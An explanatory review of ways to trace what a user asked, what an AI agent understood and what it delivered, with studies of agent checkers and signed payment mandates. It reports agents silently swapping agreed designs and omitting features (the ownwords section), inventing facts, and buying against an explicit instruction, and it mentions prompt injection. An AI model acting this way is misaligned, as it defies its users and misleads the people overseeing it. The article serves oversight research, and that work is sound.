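In Snowplow's tutorial *Track agent self-reasoning*, the agent first calls a tool on every new user message to log what it understood and how confident it is. It uses a second tool to log each decision before acting on business data, and a third to log any requirement it can't meet.

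### Five kinds of mismatch

Let A be the set of items the user asked for, U the set the agent understood, and D the set it delivered. The expression A \ U means the items in A that are missing from U. The record can show five kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Definition | What happened | When a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | A \ U | The agent left out something the user asked for | Before the work |
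| Added | U \ A | The agent included something the user's words don't contain | Before the work |
| Undone | U \ D | The agent meant to do something and didn't | After the work |
| Unrequested | D \ U | The agent did something outside its own interpretation | After the work |
| Changed value | In A, U and D, with different values | A detail such as a date or file type changed along the way | At either step |

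Before the work starts, a reader can find dropped and added items by comparing the request with the interpretation. This is another practical reason to write the interpretation early.

A mismatch isn't always a fault. An added item may be a sensible default that the user would have chosen anyway. An item can also be in A and D but missing from U, for example if the agent overlooks "don't change the phone numbers" but happens to leave them alone. Under the definitions, this item counts as both dropped and unrequested, although the user got what they asked for. It is still worth recording because the agent may change the numbers next time.

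Matching the items takes judgement, because two entries can use different words for the same thing or seem equivalent when they aren't. For example, "one row per household" and "one row per postal address" differ when two families share a house. Software can do some of this matching, but it makes mistakes too.

The agent's closing report has no column in the record. A reviewer can check it separately against the "delivered" entries.

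### The customer list, filled in

Suppose the shop owner had sent a longer request: "Remove the duplicate customers. Don't change the phone numbers. Sort the list by postcode. Save it as a CSV file." (CSV is a plain-text format for tables.) The finished record could look like this.

| Asked | Understood | Assumption | Delivered, with evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remove the duplicate customers" | Each email address appears once | "Duplicate" means a repeated email address | 960 rows remain; a count that ignores capital letters finds 6 surplus rows | Added: the email rule. Undone: 6 rows |
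| "Don't change the phone numbers" | – | – | 300 numbers differ from the original file | Dropped; the new format is unrequested |
| "Sort the list by postcode" | Put the rows in postcode order | A to Z | The rows are in their original order | Undone |
| "Save it as a CSV file" | Save as CSV | None | The folder contains an Excel file | Changed value: CSV to Excel |
| – | – | – | The "notes" column is missing | Unrequested |

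The entry next to "Don't change the phone numbers" was blank before the agent started editing the list, so the owner could have caught that fault in time. The email rule is harder to judge because the owner's request mentions neither emails nor households. Comparing the request with the interpretation shows only that the agent added the rule, and the owner has to recognise that it is wrong. Once they do, they can use the record to trace all 75 surplus letters, 69 to the assumption and 6 to the execution.

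A reviewer who compared only "understood" with "delivered" would miss the larger problem. If the capitalization fault were fixed, the list would have 954 rows and no repeated email addresses, so the first row would pass despite the 69 surplus letters. An agent that tests its work against its own plan makes the same comparison.

Comparing only "asked" with "delivered" would reveal a problem but not its source. The owner would see 960 rows for 885 households and know that something was wrong. A programmer looking for a bug would find and fix the capital letters, and might reasonably think the job was done.

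### Keeping the request unchanged

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a general design for systems of agents in which the system never changes the original intent and saves each revised interpretation or plan as a new version instead of overwriting the old one. An "intent" here combines a goal with its constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and time limits.

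For the customer list, version 1 of the interpretation might be one letter per household, and the agent might order 885 envelopes on that basis. The owner then asks for separate letters to each business contact. The software adds this message below the original request, and the agent writes version 2. If the envelope order is labeled "version 1", a reviewer can see that it was correct when the agent placed it but now needs to be changed. If the agent had overwritten version 1, the order would look like a mistake.

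Dates also help to separate an agent's faults from a user's changes of mind, which are common. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), several participants using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, changed their goal after seeing some or all of the result, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they had seen the menu. Under Sharma and Shah's rule, a new wish gets its own entry, and earlier correct work isn't counted as an error.

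The rule protects the user only if the software preserves what the user actually asked. Sharma and Shah's example, a request to summarise a customer incident and recommend what to do next, has fields for the objective, the constraints and the deadline, but none for the user's own words. The objective may already be an interpretation, and if it is wrong, the software would permanently store the misreading as the original. It would be safer to preserve the raw message and treat everything derived from it as a version. Sharma and Shah present their design as a proposal, so they support the rule with arguments rather than tests.

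The agent may not need the whole history. Outdated material in its context can affect its answers, so software could give it only the current version and keep the older ones for reviewers. StateForge maintains a current list of requirements, but a reviewer also needs to see the entries removed from it.

### Requirements traceability

Software engineers worked on the same problem long before AI agents, under the name requirements traceability. In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) define this as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. They consulted more than 100 practitioners over a year and reviewed more than 100 tools.

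Gotel and Finkelstein divided traceability at the requirements specification, the document that sets out what a system has to do. Pre-specification traceability links each requirement to its origins, such as a conversation with a customer. Post-specification traceability links it to the design and code that follow. In a three-way record, the first roughly corresponds to comparing what the user asked with what the agent understood, and the second to comparing what the agent understood with what it delivered.

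Most of the problems practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from pre-specification traceability, which the tools barely supported. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022 and found that this area had still received much less research than the links from requirements to code.

One obstacle was that the people who had to record a requirement's origins were often not the people who would benefit. According to Gotel and Finkelstein, the people doing the recording saw it as an optional extra and couldn't predict what later readers would want to know. Some of their knowledge was tacit, so they couldn't easily write it down. Readers always found something missing or out of date, and relied on asking a colleague.

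An agent makes a record easier to write because it can produce entries as it works, but someone still has to read them. Asking the agent later why it did something is also a poor substitute for asking a colleague, because the agent may invent a reason.

There is some evidence that traceability helps developers. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with traceability and half without. With traceability, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. They sketched these solutions on paper, so the experiment tested whether they knew what to change, not how well they could program. It involved no AI agents, and participants planned software changes rather than checking whether someone had understood their request.

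### Tools that keep part of the record

Most of the tools for programmers link the developer's messages to the code the agent changed. The SWE-chat logs come from the software described in Entire's *Capture checkpoints*. It collects the prompts, the transcript and the agent's tool activity, then links them to the commit in which the developer saves the code. It may not create a checkpoint if the agent changed no files or the developer never committed the work. If the developer discarded all the work because the agent misread the request, the misreading could therefore be missing from the stored history.

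Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft open format for recording whether a person, an AI or both wrote each range of lines of code. It can also link each range to the conversation that produced it. It has no dedicated field for the agent's interpretation, although tool makers can add their own data. Judging the quality of the AI's contribution is explicitly outside its scope.

Linking code to a single message can be uninformative, because the message that triggers a change may be just "Go with the first option". *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups this message with the discussion that led up to it. For Claude Code and Codex, the group includes up to five earlier messages that changed no files, as well as the agent's replies. A developer can click a line of code to read the discussion behind it and see earlier discussions that affected the same line. The group could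 still leave out a condition the developer set further back.

Tracybot can also turn a discussion into a decision record, which lists the options the agent offered and the one the developer chose, and leaves the reasons for the developer to fill in. This record is closer to an "understood" entry than a transcript is, because a reader doesn't have to search for the decision. Users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found agent logs hard to follow because the important steps were buried in dense, uniform text.

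Other tools concentrate on written requirements. In *RepoTrace* (2026), a model turns each new requirement into a structured entry that contains the files to change, the constraints on behaviour, any earlier code the change might affect, and a summary. The system keeps these entries from one round of work to the next. *ReqToCode* (2026) generates a small piece of code to represent each requirement, and developers refer to it in the program and its tests. If the link breaks, the program no longer builds. A successful build therefore confirms that the links exist, but the requirement may still misstate what the user wanted.

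Some products that answer questions about business data display their interpretation of the question. Strategy's *View AI Interpretation* describes a button that opens a window showing how an agent understood a question. In the example, a user asks about delays on Fridays in 2010, but only for the airline with the highest on-time rate. The agent's restatement is almost identical to the question, so it doesn't clarify whether "highest" refers to 2010, to Fridays or to all the data. The window also lists the steps of the calculation and can show the database query, so a user who can read them should be able to tell which meaning the agent used.

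The agent has usually answered by the time the user opens this window. This is fine when the agent has only looked something up, because a misreading has not changed anything yet. If the agent is sending a mailing, the user would need to see the interpretation before the mailing goes out.

### One developer's check against the plan

*Recommend A, implement A* is a developer's first-hand account of working with an AI assistant on ownwords, an open-source publishing tool. The assistant recommended naming each file after the article's date and short title. It then instead wrote a check that stopped when two filenames clashed, with an option to override it, although nobody had agreed to the change.

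The developer repeatedly saw this kind of substitution and two other kinds of drift. The assistant would implement only the core of a solution it had recommended in full, or leave out one of several agreed features without saying so. For larger changes, the developer now has the assistant explain how the existing code works, corrects any misunderstanding and then agrees on a plan with it. If the work will take more than one session, the plan goes into a file so that the developer can compare the finished code with it.

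The agreed plan can also be wrong. For example, two articles with the same date and short title would get the same filename even if the assistant followed the plan exactly. The developer therefore checks the code against the plan and, separately, against the requirements.

| Agreed naming rule | Rule in the code | Follows the plan? | Keeps both articles? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and short title | Date and short title | Yes | No | No |
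| Source and ID number | Source and ID number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date and short title | Source and ID number | No | Yes | No |

The code that uses source and ID numbers keeps both articles, but the developer rejects it until the plan includes the same rule. Otherwise, someone who later relied on the plan could reintroduce the old fault. The developer also wrote down the expected filenames before writing the code, to avoid basing them on the code's output.

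This is one developer's experience, with no counts of how often the method found a problem. The developer still catches the assistant drifting from the plan, and says the practical benefit is having an agreed standard to point to when it drifts.

### Where the record can fail

The "understood" entry is the agent's own account and may differ from whatever guided its actions. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* often restated two equal preferences correctly, then favoured the one that came first. In a three-way record, "asked" and "understood" would match, and the wrong product would appear only under "delivered". The record would reveal the error, but a reviewer would probably look for its cause in the execution, although the agent had followed a priority it never wrote down.

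If the user never states a wish, the "asked" column has no entry for it, and the other columns include it only if the agent guesses it. The assumption field can prompt the user to state the wish, but only if the agent identifies the assumption it made. In the Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 participants to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

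Users often don't know there was a choice to make. *Morae* (2025) reports a field study of blind and low-vision people using agents to operate apps. In 95% of cases, they were unaware that more than one valid option would have met their goal. Sighted users may do better because they can see more of the screen, but an assumption entry would help anyone who stepped away while the agent worked.

Even a useful record may go unread. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written and shown with a supposed prompt. Only 14 participants used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. These prompts were a sentence long, whereas a full record of a large job could have hundreds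 of rows.

The user doesn't need to see all of those rows. Software could first show the ones with an assumption or a mismatch, starting with those where a mistake would matter most, and store the rest in case someone needs to investigate. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study suggested something similar: highlighting unverified requirements and listing assumptions in order of importance.

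### Tests with users

No published controlled trial appears to have tested a complete record of request, interpretation and result. In a survey by Albu and colleagues, 21 of 24 participants gave Tracybot's groups of messages at least 4 out of 6 for clearly representing a developer's intent. But participants saw only screenshots, and the researchers left a comparison of reviews with and without the tool for future work.

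The closest trial is by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered research questions correctly. Each person judged four answers using an ordinary log with screenshots and four using a new display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The new display added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Both lists linked to the relevant parts of the log. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers reported.

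| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary log. Participants felt more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, possibly because of its green check marks.

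This result is evidence against one kind of record, lists that the researchers prepared by hand from the agent's own log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed it as met. A record with independent evidence under "delivered" might do better, but the trial didn't test one. Participants were also judging someone else's questions, so they couldn't recognise an assumption that conflicted with their own wishes. They could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

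In an earlier exploratory study by the same team, people caught 65% of wrong answers when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39% when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. But they saw different tasks with each display, and they took longer with the list. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tests PISTA, an Excel agent that covers more of the three-way record. PISTA first shows an editable list of decisions it has inferred from the request, such as how to handle missing values. It then works in steps and pauses after each one to show the formula it used and the cells it changed. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version that applied all its changes at once and gave a summary.

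Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without its features. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without, but these counts include problems that PISTA pointed out. The clearest benefit was in understanding. When participants explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without. Only nine of the 16 participants used the list of inferred decisions, and the study tested all of PISTA's features together, so it can't show how much the list contributed. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could be a problem if the agent's entries were wrong.

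To test the three-way record directly, researchers could have people submit their own requests, then introduce a misreading into some jobs and an execution fault into others. The researchers would fill in the "delivered" column from the files themselves. They could then measure whether people with the full record were better at noticing errors and identifying the step where they occurred than people who had only the result and the agent's report.

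## Checking automatically for mismatches

Ordinary code can compare some of the entries in a three-way record, such as whether the phone numbers in the edited customer list match the original file. Deciding whether "each email address appears once" satisfies "remove the duplicate customers" requires an AI judge. FaithDetector uses one to compare an agent's report with its log. Other checkers compare the work itself with the user's intent, and differ mainly in how they determine that intent.

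### Describing the result without seeing the request

When a model checks a file after reading the request "remove the duplicate customers", the request may bias it towards overlooking duplicates that remain. To avoid this, back-translation splits the check between two models. One describes the result without seeing the request, and the other compares that description with the request.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the method on formal specifications, which state in mathematical form what a program must do. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification described a list without its last element. A proof checker would approve a program that met this specification. The first model wrote that the output held "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged that the wrong element had been removed.

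The test set had 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. Some specifications had errors added, while others were reworded without changing their meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by noticing edits. The table gives the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of faulty ones rejected.

| Language | One judge sees both texts | Same judge, with hints | Back-translation |
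|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

The hints listed harmless rewrites and common kinds of error, and the judge in the back-translation test had them too. Most of the remaining gain came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, back-translation caught fewer faulty specifications than the judge with hints alone (88.4% compared with 95.9%).

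The benefit may also shrink as judges improve. With the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of back-translation scored within a point of the single judge with hints. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test, Mathesis, in which back-translation did clearly worse than a direct judge. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that back-translation isn't always reliable. Its own version compares the two texts clause by clause in both directions, which should help distinguish dropped items from added ones.

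These tests used short specifications, not agents' work. For the customer list, the describing model would need both the original and edited files. It might write that 40 rows with repeated email addresses are gone, 960 rows remain and 300 phone numbers have a new format. A judge should flag the phone number changes, but it may accept the removal of rows with repeated email addresses.

### Checks drawn from policies and tools

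Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, built a system that looks for the point where a failed run went wrong. AgentRx works in four steps:

1. It takes in the log of the run, descriptions of the agent's tools and, where there is one, the organisation's policy.
2. A model writes checks. Some come from the tools and policy, and others from the user's request and what has happened so far. Each check includes a condition for when it applies.
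3. The software applies the checks to each step, using code or a language model, and records every violation with its evidence.
4. A judge reads the run, the violations and a checklist. It picks the first failure from which the agent never recovered and assigns it to one of nine categories.

In one run, an agent told a customer that a shop had 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a check that recounted the options in the shop's data and found the agent's number was wrong.

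Human annotators labelled 170 failed runs for the test. The counts below come from the published percentages, which account for 169 of them.

| Category | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from what a tool returned | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | It ignored directions or took unplanned actions | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information it needed from the user | 21 |
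| Invention of new information | It made up, altered or omitted facts | 17 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misread the goal and made the wrong plan | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety rule or access restriction blocked it | 10 |
| System failure | It couldn't connect to a tool | 8 |
| Intent not supported | It had no tool for the job | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | It called a tool incorrectly | 1 |

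The next table shows how often, in percent, AgentRx and a judge with no list of violations each matched the annotators. Each AgentRx figure is the best of several configurations, so no single configuration achieved them all.

| Type of run | Exact step: AgentRx | Judge alone | Category: AgentRx | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 42.7 | 29.9 | 47.0 | 30.8 |
| Cloud incidents | 82.5 | 80.2 | 65.9 | 58.7 |
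| Web and file tasks | 36.4 | 32.6 | 46.2 | 35.6 |
| Mixed tasks from earlier studies | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.3 | 46.7 |

The cloud runs had a median of three steps, which makes it easier to find the step where a run failed. Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx located failures 75% better than prior work, but their table shows a smaller improvement over a plain judge.

In the retail runs, adding the violations to the judge's checklist raised the share of misread goals that the judge labelled correctly from 5.6% to 61.1%. With or without the violations, the judge never correctly labelled an underspecified request, although such requests were the most common cause of failure in these runs (13 of 39). A likely reason is that an instruction the user never gave doesn't produce a rule for the agent to break.

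Violations can also mislead the judge. In one cloud run, a service had stopped responding, but most of the recorded violations concerned the agent's choice of queries. AgentRx starts from runs that are known to have failed, so the test doesn't show how often it would flag a successful one. A cheaper version that writes all its checks at once costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. Human annotators needed 20 minutes or more.

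### Requirements learned from past corrections

A user's earlier corrections can supply requirements that a new request leaves out, but they are often incomplete. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 messages from SWE-chat in which developers corrected or clarified something. Of these, 135 identified a problem without saying what the developer wanted instead. LiveAsset tries to infer what the developer wanted by comparing the agent's results before and after the correction.

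In LiveAsset's example, an agent drafts a review of a hair styler that includes the claim "I save 10 min." The user objects because they never timed it. LiveAsset stores a requirement (use a placeholder when the time is unknown), the reason for it (personal claims should reflect real experience) and a fact (this user hasn't timed the styler). When a similar request arrives, it gives all three to the agent. Before the user sees the reply, a checker marks each stored requirement as met, unmet or not applicable, and has the agent fix any that are unmet. The cycle ends when no unmet requirements are left or a revision brings no improvement.

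Liu and colleagues tested this by having simulated users correct an agent over several turns, then giving an agent the original task again. The table shows the percentage of the revealed requirements that GPT-6 Luna satisfied.

| Task | No corrections | Full transcript of corrections | LiveAsset without its final check | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and reports | 21.8 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 92.5 |
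| Shopping and travel advice | 13.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 | 95.4 |
| Ordering and booking | 22.8 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 89.8 |

Most of the improvement came from simply having the corrections, and the final check added 3 to 9 points. Results on new but related tasks were mixed. On one benchmark, LiveAsset scored slightly higher than the full transcript with GPT-6 Luna (95.6 versus 93.3) but well below it with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (86.6 versus 95.7).

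The final check missed some unmet requirements, but the agent fixed nearly all of those the check found. Two models each attempted 20 of the research and reporting tasks twice, and the published percentages imply that their first drafts left 30 requirements unmet. The check found 19 of these, and the agent then fixed 18. With GPT-6 Luna, four of 40 runs passed the check with a requirement still unmet. The checker was the same model as the agent, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a different one would have found more.

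The check also happens after the agent's tools have taken effect. This works for a draft review, but not for a mailing, because the letters would already be in the post.

### Reconstructing what the user wanted at each point

Dated entries distinguish an agent's faults from a user's changes of mind, but a checker may have only a recording of the session. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) offers a way to recover those changes from the recording, although they built their system to simulate users in tests of coding agents.

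SWE-WhatIf reads a recorded session and lists the outcomes the user wanted. It records criteria for each outcome's success and, where relevant, the conditions that led the user to raise or drop it. For example, a developer may ask for a test only after the agent has built a feature. When a new agent attempts the same job, the software checks each of the agent's turns against these criteria and conditions. It then updates each outcome's status, such as "blocked" (the user has no reason to ask yet), "raised" or "dropped", and writes the user's next message.

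In the customer-list example, separate letters for business contacts would be "blocked" until something prompted the owner to ask for them, so the earlier envelope order wouldn't count as a mistake.

Across 89 real sessions, SWE-WhatIf's messages were the most similar to what the users had written, scoring 53.2 out of 100 compared with 51.3 for the next best simulator. Kim and colleagues then ran each session with two agents, one instructed to avoid the actions the user had objected to and one instructed to repeat them. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided them won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With the other three simulators, its win rate was not significantly different from chance.

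In 52.2% of replays, the simulated user also asked for extra work that the real user had never requested, and in 33.1% it asked for something too early. Both errors could cause false alarms in a mismatch detector. The reconstruction also treats some results as wanted because the user accepted them without comment, so a mistake the user didn't notice could become part of the standard.

### Separate scores for understanding and execution

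Suppose two agents each leave 69 surplus rows in the customer list. The first took "duplicate" to mean a repeated email address and removed every such row. The second understood that the owner wanted one row per household, but a bug in its code made it miss 69 rows. A score that only counts surplus rows would be the same for both, although the first agent needs a clearer request and the second needs its code fixed.

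A judge can instead give separate scores for literal compliance and for satisfying the user's intent, each from 0 to 2, for example. The agent that removed every repeated email address might get 2 for compliance and 0 for intent. The judge needs evidence beyond the original request to score intent, such as the user's later correction. *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) similarly measures whether an output has the form the user asked for separately from whether it preserves their specific intent.

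Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* describes ready-made judges that cover different parts of the problem:

| Evaluator | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent resolution | Whether the agent correctly identified what the user wanted | 1 to 5, with a default pass mark of 3 |
| Task adherence | Whether its actions followed its instructions, rules and policies | Pass or fail |
| Task completion | Whether the user got a usable result that meets every requirement | Pass or fail |

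All three evaluators take the conversation and the agent's response, which can include its tool calls and their results. Microsoft recommends the intent score for finding output that "seems fluent but addresses the wrong objective". But the evaluators don't completely separate understanding from execution. Task adherence relies partly on the developer's standing instructions, so an agent could follow every company policy and still misread the customer.

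Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, provide some evidence for dividing the work among several judges. They used six, each with a narrow job, such as assessing the agent's plan or checking whether the agent followed it. Together they found 267 of 281 errors that people had marked in logs of research tasks, while a single judge found at most 154. The difference was largest for minor errors. However, having six chances to notice each error may explain part of the gain.

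Some tasks fail even though neither the user nor the agent misunderstood anything. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login. The paper's Universal Verifier, which checks agents that operate web pages, would give this agent full marks for process and record the outcome as a failure.

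### False alarms and agreement with people

Judges are least reliable at judging whether an agent understood the user. *Evaluating AI Agents*, from Microsoft (kaiqi, 2026), compared several of the company's evaluators with seven human experts on invented conversations about maps and weather. On relevance and tool use, the best models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On intent resolution, the first version of the evaluator matched the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts 66.0% of the time and the second version 75.7%, while the experts agreed with each other 89% to 93% of the time.

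The evaluator could also give the same input different scores. Over 100 runs on one input, GPT-4.1 gave a score of 3 in 40 runs and 4 in 60. Both scores pass under the default setting, but if a company raised the pass mark to 4, the same input would pass or fail by chance. All the judges in this study came from the GPT-4 family, so current models may do better.

Narrow judges can also produce many false alarms. When Jia and colleagues' judge for plan quality reported an error, the annotators had marked one in only 37% of cases. The figure was 52% for the judge that checked whether the agent followed its plan. Both figures probably understate how often the judges were right, because Jia and colleagues found that the annotators had missed some real errors.

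False alarms become a larger problem when mismatches are rare. In the Lean test, where about half of the specifications were faulty, the results imply that back-translation caught 88.4% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 12.6% of the good ones. If only 50 of 1,000 jobs contained a mismatch, a checker with the same error rates would catch 44 of them and wrongly flag about 120 good jobs. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and a user might soon stop reading them.

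Rosset and colleagues found that judges often invent requirements the user never stated, which is another source of false alarms. They reduced the problem with more careful criteria, and their verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

### What makes a checker independent

Amster and colleagues cite research showing that model judges favour their own output, which is a reason to use a different model for the check. But there is little direct evidence that this helps with misread requests. In the back-translation tests, using Gemini 3.7 Flash for both steps instead of pairing it with Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. Neither model had written the specifications, so this doesn't show what happens when a model checks its own work.

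Better evidence supports limiting what the checker sees. When the describing model could read the requirement, the share of faulty specifications the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that writes and applies its criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did, so their verifier writes the criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. Konstantinou and colleagues likewise found that models caught more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the faulty code. A checker should probably form its own reading of a request before it sees the agent's interpretation, though none of these studies tested that directly.

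The checker also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, has a judge that reads a log of the conversation and tool call results but not the account records. If a result is missing from the log or out of order, the judge can reach the wrong verdict, so a separate audit also uses the account records.

For web tasks, the Universal Verifier gives screenshots more weight than the agent's claims. It accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs as successes, while two older verifiers accepted at least 22% and 45%. The older systems also used screenshots, but they ran on older models and selected the images differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better evidence.

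None of these precautions would reveal that the shop owner wants one letter per household. LiveAsset might have this preference on record if the owner had corrected an earlier mailing. Otherwise, the checker would have to ask the owner, for example by showing them a sample case.

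## Signed records of what a shopping agent was told to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) uses a hypothetical purchase to show why accurate records may not settle a dispute. A user tells a shopping agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order coming through the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge, but nothing in these records links the charge to the task.

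The retailer couldn't have known about the instruction. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act in a user's account without knowing the password. The app presents an access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The token shows the retailer that the agent may use the account, but it doesn't include the instruction "do not buy it", which stays with the agent's provider.

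A three-way record would expose this error if one company held every entry, but here the entries are spread across three companies, which may each identify the same customer differently. Payment companies have therefore begun writing technical standards for records that accompany a purchase and that each company can check.

### A signed paraphrase of the request

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The standard is built around mandates, which are statements of what an agent may buy or pay. Each mandate has a digital signature, so other companies can check who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since.

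In the first version of the AP2 specification, a user present at checkout signed a *cart mandate* with the exact items and price. A user who wanted the agent to buy something later, in their absence, signed an *intent mandate*. The agent wrote this mandate, which could include product categories or item numbers, permitted payment methods, an expiry time and a "Prompt Playback", the agent's plain-language account of how it understood the prompt. The user had to approve this account, for example with a fingerprint, so the intent mandate contained a signed restatement of the request. Google left full support for purchases in the user's absence to a later version.

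The technical guide to AP2's first version includes a sample intent mandate for a refundable purchase. Its description is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and the fields for merchants and item numbers are empty. The format has only one field for the user's own words and the agent's paraphrase, so the description could be either. Ordinary software can't check a purchase against "cool" or "my size", so someone would have to interpret the request again.

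That could be the merchant. In another of the specification's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, for up to $1,000, and the merchant has three kinds of seat that qualify. The merchant can ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest. The specification leaves this choice to the merchant, which has to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers.

Some intent mandates also left out the budget. Chiao quotes instructions for an early sample agent to leave the user's price guidance out of the mandate and use it only to filter product recommendations. Presumably this was to keep the merchant from seeing the budget and raising its price. But without the budget, the signed mandate can't be used to prove that the agent overspent.

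### Limits first, then a purchase

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaces the cart and intent mandates with a *checkout mandate*, which covers what the agent may buy. It also changes the *payment mandate* to cover how the agent may pay. Each mandate can be open, which sets limits, or closed, which authorises one specific purchase.

A purchase in the user's absence works like this:

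1. The user describes the task, and the agent turns it into two open mandates. The checkout mandate can list acceptable items, quantities and merchants. The payment mandate can set a maximum amount, a budget for repeated purchases, permitted cards and a range of dates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the mandates to the user. If the user approves, the software signs them and ties them to that agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
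3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout with the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this checkout. Both contain a hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the items with the open checkout mandate and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout.
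7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they see the final cart and approve the closed mandates themselves.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out the checks. This makes the checks more independent of the agent than those done by an AI judge that reads the agent's own log.

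Splitting the mandate in two also lets the credential provider enforce the price limit without the merchant seeing it. The limit is in the open payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider. A merchant that processes its own payments might still see it.

### What each signature proves

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a related standard, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with AP2 or other protocols. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, describes a format with three layers, and *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the card issuer to the user to the agent.

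| Who signs | What the signature covers | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | The link between a customer and a payment card, for about a year | This customer may use this card | It gives no information about any particular purchase |
| User | Limits on what the agent may do | Someone with the user's key approved these limits | The limits may not match the request |
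| Agent | One purchase | The agent the user authorised made this purchase | The agent may have chosen badly within the limits |

Fourez writes that the record "captures the consumer's specific instructions". Mastercard's technical summary, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, makes the narrower claim that the chain provides evidence that the agent acted within the scope the user delegated. Pico points out that proof of authorisation doesn't show that an agent can be trusted, in a post on the blog of a company that wants to fill that gap.

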